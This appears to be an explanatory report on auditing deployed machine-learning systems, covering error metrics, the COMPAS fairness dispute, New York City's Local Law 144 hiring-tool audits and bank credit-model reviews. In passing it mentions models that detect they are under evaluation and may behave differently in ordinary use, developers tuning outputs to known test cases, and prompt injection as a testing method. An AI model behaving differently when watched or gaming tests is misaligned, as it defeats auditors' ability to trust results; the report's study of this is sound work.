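# How deployed machine-learning systems are audited for fairness, security and reliability

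## What an audit of a deployed system involves

A machine-learning system is software whose behaviour comes from patterns in data instead of rules written by a programmer. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to warn of sepsis, and many newer products use language models, which produce text in reply to a prompt. An audit is a structured examination of such a system against stated criteria, and it leads to a reported conclusion, supported by evidence, that other people can rely on. A system is deployed once an organisation uses it on real people or real tasks. The developer is the organisation that built the system, and the deployer is the one that uses it; sometimes one company is both.

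Auditing is much older than machine learning. *Audit*, a glossary entry of the European Union Agency for Railways, uses the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition of an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it meets the audit criteria. Auditors must not be responsible for what they examine. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) allow the criteria to include laws, published standards and the organisation's own policies, so a company can pass an audit against an undemanding policy that it wrote itself.

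A benchmark test is narrower than an audit. It runs a model on a fixed set of tasks, usually before release, and scores only the model, whereas an audit may also cover the data, the surrounding software and the staff who act on the output. Developers can also build a model to do well on a known test, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a precedent.

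Routine monitoring also differs from an audit in that an operator can monitor a system for years without stating a criterion or reporting to anyone outside. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines monitoring as any type of measurement after a system enters at least partial operation. An auditor can use monitoring logs as evidence.

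Certification is a formal statement that an organisation or product meets a standard, and it normally follows an audit. In AI, the certificate often covers a management system, which is the set of policies and procedures a firm uses to run its AI work. A firm can therefore hold a certificate even if a particular model performs badly. The standard ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets out who may audit and certify these management systems. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), it governs the certifier's impartiality but not the audit evidence.

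*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) treats audits as a large part of assurance, which means giving others justified confidence in a system. In this scheme, an audit looks back at outcomes, while assurance also covers how the system is built and aims to improve it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) requires an audit to end in a determination, such as a pass or a fail, but does not require this of a risk assessment. Much published work uses the word "audit" more loosely than these definitions allow. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on audits of integrated AI systems, found that most of the audits had no external, independent auditor, fewer than 5 per cent referred to an established standard or certification, and over 66 per cent were concepts or proposals.

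### Who audits, and with what access

An internal, or first-party, audit is carried out by an organisation's own staff or by people acting on its behalf. A customer-commissioned audit, which ISO calls second-party, examines a supplier for the organisation that buys from it. For example, a hospital might send auditors to the company that sells it a warning model. A third-party audit is carried out by a body independent of both developer and deployer, whoever pays for it. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) defines the terms differently. It classes a consultancy hired by the developer as a second-party auditor, and only an organisation with no contract with the developer as a third party. The same audit can therefore be called second-party or third-party, so a reader has to find out who paid the auditor.

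More independent auditors tend to have less access. Internal auditors can see nearly everything but share an interest with the people they examine, while outside auditors have less at stake but often see much less.

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the system and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's weights (the numbers set by training), activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given input) and gradients (how a result would shift if those numbers changed slightly), and train the model further to bring out abilities that ordinary use does not reveal. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives these definitions and places grey-box access, with limited internal information, between the two. It adds "outside-the-box" access to code, documentation, training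 data and the developer's own test results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit, but how much more auditors need is disputed, especially for the most capable models.

### Five activities

Data checks cover where the records behind a system came from, whether they are complete, and whether they include enough people like those the system will be used on. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of CelebA, a collection of face photographs in which 77.8 per cent of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under. Auditors also need to check their own data in the same way.

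To test for fairness, auditors calculate the same measure for each group, such as the share of women and of men whom a model recommends for interview, and compare the figures. This requires a record of each person's group, which deployers often lack.

In prompt-level testing, a tester sends planned sets of prompts to a language model and scores the replies, either by hand or with a second language model, called a model judge. The result depends heavily on which prompts the tester thought of. Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the test can change the outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

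Output monitoring repeats such checks on the system's outputs while it is in use, either taken from its logs or sampled from outside. It is the main defence against drift, in which the inputs, the outcomes or the model change over time and earlier test results become unreliable.

In a security review, reviewers look for ways to make the system leak data or break its rules. They commonly use red teaming, which means authorised attempts to cause such failures so that the developer can fix the weaknesses. With language models, they also try prompt injection, in which they plant text in a document, message or web page and check whether the model wrongly treats it as an instruction.

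### Why the form of the output matters

A predictive model returns a score, class or ranking for a defined case, such as an applicant or a patient. The auditor judges this output against the real outcome, known as the ground truth. For example, if a credit model gives each of 500 borrowers a 12 per cent chance of default, the auditor can later check whether about 60 of them defaulted. Outcomes may take years to arrive, and some are never known, such as whether an applicant the bank turned away would have repaid.

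A language model produces free-form text, and often no later event shows whether the text was right. Two good summaries of a patient's record may have almost no sentences in common, while a third may read just as well but get one dose wrong. The auditor therefore needs a written standard for a good reply and a grader to apply it, and must also check that the grader applies it correctly.

Rao and colleagues note that AI outputs are typically non-deterministic, so the same input can produce subtly or even vastly different behaviour. One run per prompt is therefore weak evidence. If a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt 5 per cent of the time, a single trial will miss the fault 95 times in 100, and even twenty independent trials will miss it about 36 times in 100. The auditor can report an estimated failure rate with a margin of error. Some models have also detected that they were under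 evaluation, which does not happen with a credit score and raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use.

### Measuring errors

Auditors can compare a predictive model's outputs with actual outcomes, so they describe the model's mistakes with a small set of standard measures. The invented counts below are for a model that flags borrowers as likely to default.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
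|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulted | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Repaid | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

The selection rate is the share of all people whom the model flags, here 16 per cent (160 of 1,000). The false positive rate is the share flagged among those who repaid, 5 per cent (40 of 800). The false negative rate is the share missed among those who defaulted, 40 per cent (80 of 200). The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who defaulted, 75 per cent (120 of 160). The base rate is the share of all people, flagged or not, who defaulted, 20 per cent (200 of 1,000).

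A model is calibrated if events happen about as often as its scores predict. For example, if it gives 100 borrowers a 30 per cent risk of default, roughly 30 of them should default. In disputes about fairness, calibration usually means that a given score corresponds to the same likelihood of the event in every group.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who defaulted has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who repaid, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The 200 people in the table who defaulted and the 800 who repaid form 200 × 800 = 160,000 pairs. If the flag were the only score, the model would rank 120 × 760 = 91,200 pairs correctly and 80 × 40 = 3,200 the wrong way round, and the other 65,600 would be ties. The AUROC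 would then be (91,200 + 32,800) / 160,000 = 0.775. Because AUROC does not depend on where the deployer sets the cut-off, it does not show how many people a particular cut-off will harm.

### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an audit of COMPAS, a commercial score developed by a company then called Northpointe, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the method. The reporters had less than black-box access because they could not run test cases through the software. They used a public records request to obtain the scores of 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 scored before trial. They then matched names and dates of birth to court records and counted anyone arrested again within two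 years as a reoffender. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75 per cent of the matches were wrong.

COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica treated everything above the "low" band of 1 to 4 as a prediction of reoffending, and for defendants with two years of follow-up its counts give these rates:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
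| Selection rate (scored medium or high) | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher-risk. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to have been rated low-risk. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants.

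Northpointe replied that a fair score should instead have the same positive predictive value in each group, a condition called predictive parity, and showed that COMPAS met it at the cut-offs of interest. ProPublica's own figures for positive predictive value, 63 and 59 per cent, are close. Other critics of the investigation tested for calibration between the groups, and COMPAS passed that too. Positive predictive value is useful to a judge, who knows the score and wants to know what it implies about the person in court. In its reply to the company, ProPublica took the side of defendants, particularly those whom the score had wrongly marked as future criminals. The false positive rate measures the risk of that error.

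COMPAS could hardly have satisfied both. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed this with an identity that ties the error rates to the base rate, p:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value. The identity follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the score correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. There are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each correct flag, so multiplying this ratio by the number of correct flags gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

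Now suppose that COMPAS had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for both groups, and that these were the values ProPublica found for all defendants together, 61.4 per cent and 37.4 per cent. The second factor in the identity is then 0.386/0.614, or 0.629, and the third is 0.626. Only the first factor differs between the groups, at 0.514/0.486, or 1.058, for Black defendants and 0.394/0.606, or 0.650, for white defendants.

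Black defendants: 1.058 × 0.629 × 0.626 = 0.42

White defendants: 0.650 × 0.629 × 0.626 = 0.26

The false positive rates still differ by 16 percentage points. A developer could equalise them only by letting the false negative rates diverge or by giving up predictive parity. All three measures can be equal only if the base rates match or the predictions are perfect.

Which criterion a court should prefer depends on what the score triggers, not on the arithmetic alone. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives high-risk defendants a maximum penalty and everyone else a minimum. For a Black defendant and a white defendant who would not reoffend, the expected difference in penalty is the gap between maximum and minimum multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. On ProPublica's figures, if a high-risk label added twelve months, the Black defendant could expect about two and a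 half months more. Where a high score brings help instead of punishment, as with some tools for supervising people after conviction, the same difference would mean that Black people who would not reoffend get help more often than white people who would not.

The data were also flawed. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing error that had left too many reoffenders in the two-year dataset. Correcting it lowered the overall reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent. This changes the positive predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. The base rates in the calculation above are too high, but the argument requires only that they differ. A deeper problem is that the data use arrests as a stand-in for crimes. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, that bias enters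 the ground truth and affects both sides' figures.

### From internal checks to continuous monitoring

Outside audits such as ProPublica's come after a system has affected people. In 2020, Raji and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed that companies should also audit their own products before launch. Their framework has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Auditors first review the intended use and its likely social impact, then identify who built each part and list the ways the product could fail. They collect the documents that describe the data and the model, and test for the failures that matter most. The last stage produces a plan for repairs and a record of the key decisions. The paper gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, auditors approve a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, once the team has dealt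 with the risks. In the second, the audit may lead to the cancellation of a tool for screening reports of child abuse.

The framework was influential as a description of the documents an audit should produce. The paper concedes a weakness common to internal audits, which is that the auditors share an interest with the product team and the audit can turn into reputation management. The framework also does not specify how close two groups' error rates must be for a product to be acceptable.

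An audit done before launch, or at any single time, can also become outdated quickly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that changes to a model, its software or its users' behaviour can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change.

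Vadlamani and colleagues go further and treat auditing as a statistical problem, in which the auditor continuously monitors a system for constraint violations under uncertainty. The auditor first turns a desired property into a measurable constraint, such as a false positive rate of no more than 10 per cent. The auditor then uses data from live use to estimate the risk that the system is breaking the constraint, and a risk above an agreed threshold triggers intervention. The result feeds into the next update of the model.

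Live data are noisy, so a measured error rate can exceed the limit by chance. Suppose that in one month the model wrongly flags 13 of 100 people who should have passed. With so few cases, chance alone moves the observed rate of 13 per cent by about 3 points either way, so the excess over the limit is weak evidence of a violation. With 130 wrong flags among 1,000 people, the margin is about 1 point and the violation is fairly clear. Repeated checks are a further problem because, if each monthly check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a year of independent checks has a 46 per cent chance of at least one. The proposal therefore draws on statistical methods for decisions made in sequence.

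The paper is a position statement and reports no audit of a live system. One of the techniques it favours, conformal prediction, attaches a guaranteed margin of error to a model's outputs. In its basic form, the guarantee requires the new data to be exchangeable with the old, meaning that shuffling the two together would make no statistical difference. Drift, a main reason for monitoring, can break that condition. The authors acknowledge that ground truth may be late or missing, and that safety, unlike fairness, still lacks definitions precise enough to monitor.

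Continuous monitoring would not have ended the argument over COMPAS either. Vadlamani and colleagues describe how a single auditing tool confirmed both ProPublica's claim and Northpointe's, depending on which definition of fairness it was given, so someone has to choose the definition. In American employment law, regulators have supplied one, the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, a selection rate less than 0.8 times that of the most-selected group is a sign of adverse impact. The ratio of the two rates is called the impact ratio.

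## Hiring tools audited under New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has allowed employers in the city to use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has calculated the tools' impact ratios within the past year and the employer has published them. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. Researchers have since collected and checked the published audits, and New York State has examined how well the city enforces the law.

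### Which tools the law covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* concerns software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to issue a score, classification or recommendation. It applies only when an employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in screening candidates for a job or employees for promotion. The law covers tools used only to select people for interviews, but not spreadsheets or junk-mail filters.

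The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law applies only if the job is linked to an office in the city and the candidate has applied for a specific position. A recruiter who runs a model over a bank of old résumés to decide whom to invite therefore does not need an audit.

Before using a covered tool, an employer must obtain a bias audit from someone who had no part in building or using the tool and has no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must then post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the rate and impact ratio for each group, and the number of people whose group is unknown. It must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool.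 Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

Local Law 144 requires employers to publish their audit results, even good ones, but doesn't penalize bad results. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.5, for example, has complied. According to the department, employers need not take any specific action on the results, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

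Whether a tool needs an audit depends largely on the words "substantially assist or replace". Under the rule that the City of New York adopted in 2023, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including people. For example, two employers might license the same résumé-scoring model. One gives the score 40 per cent of the weight in its decision, and a recruiter's rating and a work sample 30 per cent each, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score 30 per cent and the other two criteria 35 per cent each, so it doesn't need one, provided the score never overrules the recruiter. As Wright and colleagues point out, the difference is entirely in how the employers use the tool, and an applicant to both firms cannot see it.

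Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, and there is no formal procedure for challenging their decision. *New York City’s Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024), published by the New York State Society of Certified Public Accountants, reports an interview with Ben Fichter, co-founder of the audit firm ConductorAI. According to Fichter, many employers reason that their tool "doesn't entirely replace human decision-making" and so falls outside the law. That reasoning is wrong under the text of the rule, because a tool that only assists is still covered if its score carries the most weight.

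### How auditors calculate the ratio

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women.

Men: 50/100 = 0.50, and 0.50/0.50 = 1.00

Women: 40/100 = 0.40, and 0.40/0.50 = 0.80

The women's ratio is exactly on the four-fifths line. With one woman fewer it would be 0.78, just below the line. Neither figure is strong evidence, because the rule does not account for chance. If the tool treated men and women alike and selected 45 per cent of each on average, a gap of ten or more people in either direction would still occur about one time in six. In a large pool, a tool can pass the rule despite a gap that chance cannot plausibly explain. If 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply and the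 tool advances 5,000 men and 4,200 women, the ratio is 0.84, well above the line, even though 800 fewer women advance.

Auditors repeat the calculation for each race and ethnicity category used in federal employment reports, and for each combination of race and sex. Some of these groups are very small. In the city's worked example, which has 2,571 applicants, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women (41.2 per cent) and 52.2 per cent of white men. The impact ratio is therefore 0.79, but one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data if they justify this in writing, so the groups with the least data often have no published ratio.

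Many tools give each candidate a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. The auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. This share is the group's scoring rate under the rule, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest group's rate. But an employer with hundreds of applicants for a few posts will set its cut-off far above the median. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 100, 70 men and 30 women, the selection rates are 14 and 6 per cent and the ratio is 0.43. Gerchick and colleagues call the median an unrealistic choice for this reason and recommend measuring disparities at every point in the distribution of scores.

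The meaning of the ratio also depends on whether being selected is good or bad for the candidate. Two of the tools in the collection detect possible cheating, so being selected is bad. If a plagiarism detector flags 2 per cent of one group and 4 per cent of another, the first group has a ratio of 0.5 even though it is better off. The ratio between the groups is 0.98 if it is calculated from the people the detector clears.

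Applicants who do not state their race or sex are a larger problem. The auditor leaves them out of the rates and reports only how many there were. If the 100 men and 100 women above were joined by 20 people of unknown sex, 4 of whom the tool advanced, the published ratio would still be 0.80. If all 20 were women, the women's selection rate would actually be 44/120, or 36.7 per cent, and their ratio would fall to 0.73. If all 20 were men, the men's rate would be 54/120, or 45 per cent, and the women's ratio would rise to 0.89. The department does not allow auditors to infer an applicant's race or sex.

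### What the published audits contain

Wright and colleagues tried to measure compliance in the law's first months. Their 155 student investigators, acting as job seekers, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (about 5 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3 per cent).

The other 95 per cent did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no report on its website may have no covered tool, have decided that its tool is out of scope, still be looking for an auditor, or have finished an audit and withheld it. Employers may also send notices to candidates by email. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but cannot tell whether any of the others are breaking the law.

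The same discretion may explain why the published results looked so good. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96 per cent of the impact ratios were above 0.8. An employer with a poor result has a financial reason not to publish it, because fines for one continuing violation come to at most $547,500 a year ($1,500 for each of 365 days), while a discrimination case based on the published figures could cost much more. Alternatively, the tools may really produce ratios above 0.8, since vendors have long aimed to meet the four-fifths rule. The published audits are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

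In a much larger study, Gerchick and colleagues, a team from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several universities, looked for every bias audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no central collection, so they searched employers' careers pages, job advertisements and privacy policies as well as auditors' websites, ran keyword searches, and compared their list with those of other researchers. The work took hundreds of hours. Some employers and auditors had replaced the old audit with the new year's at the same web address. The team saved permanent copies of the audits they found, but still had to drop one report that disappeared before they could verify their data.

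They collected 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations and covering 116 audits, each for one tool and one type of position. Only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had posted reports, although an industry survey found that more than 98 per cent of them use software to track applicants. Not all such software falls under the law, so the gap is another case of null compliance. The law also requires a new audit every year, but the team could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

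The rule directs auditors to use historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool, and 75 per cent of the reports did. An employer may rely on data pooled from several employers if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. The department sets no minimum share for the employer's own data and does not require the pooled records to come from the same type of job. Readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit. Reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, appeared to include results from the same analyses. Employers also set different cut-offs for the same tool, so a pooled ratio can look acceptable when one contributor's ratio is poor.

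Auditors may use test data when there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. The department does not define that phrase, and it requires only an explanation of where the test data came from. Test data was used in 16 per cent of the reports, and the team could not identify the data source in another 9 per cent. In one case the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. In another, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group. Random scores give ratios close to 1 in any large sample, however the tool treats real applicants, so these audits provide almost no evidence.

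In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from sex alone. This finding may be less serious than it looks, because an audit with fourteen combined groups, some with only a few dozen people, has many chances to produce a low ratio by accident. In 41 per cent of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group had a rate less than four-fifths of the white rate, and the rest showed no clear pattern. Auditors also calculated the ratio inconsistently. In 54 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rule requires.

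Gerchick and colleagues then asked how much the missing records could matter. Some applicants had not given their race or sex in 83 per cent of the audits, and in several audits these people far outnumbered those whose group was known. For a group with *a* applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants of unknown group, the team calculated the lowest and highest possible selection rates:

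s/(a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(a + x)

Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belong to the group. The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all. Dividing each limit by the highest group's published rate gives a range for the impact ratio. In the example of 100 men and 100 women with 20 unknown applicants, the women's rate could be from 40/120 to 60/120, so their ratio could be from 0.67 to 1.00. The range is wider than in the earlier calculation because a published summary need not show that the tool selected 4 of the 20.

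On this basis, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This worst case does not mean that 70 per cent of the tools' results breached the four-fifths rule, because the missing people are unlikely all to belong to one group, as the paper acknowledges. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, 28 per cent of the ratios could fall below 0.8. The paper doubts that assumption as well, since people who decline to answer may differ from those who do. The true share is uncertain, but enough data are missing to overturn many of the published results. The paper recommends reporting the selection rate among applicants who did not answer, which could narrow the range with little extra work for the auditor.

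Some auditors and vendors nevertheless drew firm conclusions. One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even where the vast majority of applicants had no recorded race or sex. The team found no published audit by that firm in which a tool failed.

### How the city enforced the law

In June 2025, the department's then commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told a city council committee that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for this law, and had not had many complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

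In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published Audit Report 2024-N-6 on the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective". State auditors phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying, particularly as applicants rarely know whether a tool falls under the law.

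The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same 32, concerning the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. City staff had not used their own formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to advise them. The sample also favoured employers. Timko and Schmidt explain that the companies came from publications by Cornell University and the ACLU that listed employers with published audits. The review therefore could not identify employers that should have published an audit but did not.

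Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits. The firm conducted many of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, including the ones with duplicated results. It benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement, but the main figures in its account match those in DLA Piper's.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to give complainants clearer instructions, track complaints better, seek advice from the technology office, check that employers renew their audits each year, and hold interviews and see demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. But it declined to research why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without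 a complaint. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the state had found, although it might review some.

Counting the accepted recommendations understates the importance of the refusals. Better handling of complaints helps only if applicants can recognise a violation, and under null compliance they usually cannot. The department could ask employers directly which tools they use and how much weight they give the scores, but it has little occasion to do so when it relies on complaints.

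Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has since become the department's commissioner, following Zohran Mamdani's election as mayor, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the department had more money and staff and a new division for research and data analysis. It lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. Levine stressed enforcing existing laws in a speech on AI that autumn, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

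It is less clear how far this has reached Local Law 144. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), published in August, still warned employers not to mistake "quiet enforcement activity" for low risk. The rules have not changed. That month, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, listed only the 2023 rule and questions. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how these and other algorithmic tools affect employees but does not change the audits.

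According to the Washington Legal Foundation, an Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers to use AI with a discriminatory effect. Local Law 144 requires employers to measure such effects but does not ban them. The foundation also describes a Connecticut law, due to take effect in October 2027, that draws on Local Law 144 and requires notices to candidates but omits the New York law's central requirement, a bias audit. Connecticut courts may still consider an employer's anti-bias testing as evidence in a discrimination case.

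### What an impact ratio can and cannot show

Regulators and applicants can use a published ratio as a reason to question a hiring tool. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates discrimination at work, would normally have to pursue a complaint to get the same figures. A ratio of 0.6 would justify a close look at the tool if the data came from the employer's own use of it, covered thousands of applicants and had few missing records. A series of such ratios could show whether a disparity was growing, if each report also gave the tool's version and the period the data covered.

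The ratio measures a disparity but does not explain it. One group may have had fewer applicants with a required licence, or the model may have penalised something unrelated to the job, such as a gap in employment. An auditor can distinguish these causes only with data on applicants' qualifications and some access to the model, or with a controlled experiment, such as submitting pairs of résumés that differ only in the name. A high ratio also does not show that the employer's hiring is fair, because other software or a biased interviewer may screen people out later.

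The required calculation leaves out age, disability and pregnancy, even though employers have long discriminated against applicants on each of these grounds. Gerchick and colleagues cite research that found industry lobbying helped keep the law focused on race and sex. A video-interview tool could mark down every applicant with a speech impairment and still have perfect ratios for race and sex. The audit also doesn't cover security, so a vendor can have a current bias audit while strangers can read its applicants' records, as happened with a hiring chatbot discussed in a later section.

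The audit also does not measure accuracy. A lottery would score close to 1.00 for every large group but would be useless for finding good employees. To calculate a false negative rate, as ProPublica did for COMPAS, an auditor would need to know which rejected applicants would have done the job well, but employers see only the work of the people they hire.

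## Credit models in United States banks

American lenders have tested their credit models for discrimination for decades, and regulators have expected them to do more than publish a disparity ratio. If a model rejected applicants from one group disproportionately, regulators expected the lender to look for another model that would meet its business needs with a smaller gap between groups.

The federal statutes behind this work are the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which covers all kinds of credit, and the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which covers mortgages. Both forbid disparate treatment, which means basing a decision on a protected characteristic such as race or sex, or on a close stand-in for one. Regulators have also long applied both acts to disparate impact, in which a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without good enough reason. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship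 of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), a civil rights law firm's report on an online lender, sets out the usual test for disparate impact. The auditor asks whether the model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group, whether it serves a legitimate business need, and whether a less discriminatory alternative would also serve that need. In July 2026 a federal regulator removed disparate impact from the rule that implements the 1974 act, so the practices below developed under stricter rules than those now in force.

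Lenders rarely describe these reviews in public. The best evidence of what happens inside banks is *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), which is based on interviews about the reviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors, held before that change. The sample includes no one from a small lender or a state regulator, and people who do this work have reasons to present it well.

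### Risk rating and the review of variables

A bank first rates a model's risk to decide how closely to examine it. The more directly the model's output affects customers, the higher the rating, so a model that approves loans or sets interest rates gets the deepest review.

Reviewers then remove protected characteristics from the inputs and ask whether each remaining variable has an intuitive connection with creditworthiness. A former regulator told Black and colleagues that lenders often keep colour-coded lists of variables. Modellers may not use red variables, yellow ones need further analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible link with credit.

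Auditors then run statistical tests, because a variable that seems harmless can carry much the same information as a prohibited one. Relman Colfax counts a variable as a close proxy only if its predictive value comes solely or largely from its correlation with a protected characteristic. The length of a credit history, for example, rises with age, but it may also help to predict repayment among people of the same age. An auditor can check this by training the model only on borrowers under 62, with and without the variable, and then doing the same for older borrowers. If the variable still improves predictions within an age group, its predictive value does not come solely from distinguishing older borrowers from younger ones. Lenders can also cap such a variable, for instance by treating every account older than 120 months as 120 months old.

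This method examines the variables that enter the model. A machine-learning model can combine several harmless inputs into a proxy for race, which the method would miss.

### How lenders estimate race

Outside mortgage lending, a lender usually has no record of its applicants' race, because federal rules generally forbid it to ask, with an exception for data that it collects to test itself. Many lenders use an estimate called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) instead. It starts with the racial mix of people who share the applicant's surname in census data, then adjusts for where the applicant lives:

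P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) / (the same product, summed over all groups)

Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white. The applicant lives in a district that is home to 4 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. The probability that the applicant is Black is then (0.5 × 4) / (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1), or 0.8. The lender can count this person as 0.8 of a Black applicant, or label every applicant above a cut-off probability as Black.

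Wrong labels distort the impact ratio. Imagine a lender that approves 70 per cent of Black applicants and 80 per cent of white applicants, a true ratio of 0.875. Among the people it labels Black, 20 per cent are white, and among those it labels white, 5 per cent are Black. If the mistakes have nothing to do with approval, the lender will measure these rates:

Labelled Black: 0.80 × 70 + 0.20 × 80 = 72 per cent

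Labelled white: 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 70 = 79.5 per cent

The measured ratio is 0.91. A lender that investigates only ratios below 0.90 would wrongly stop there.

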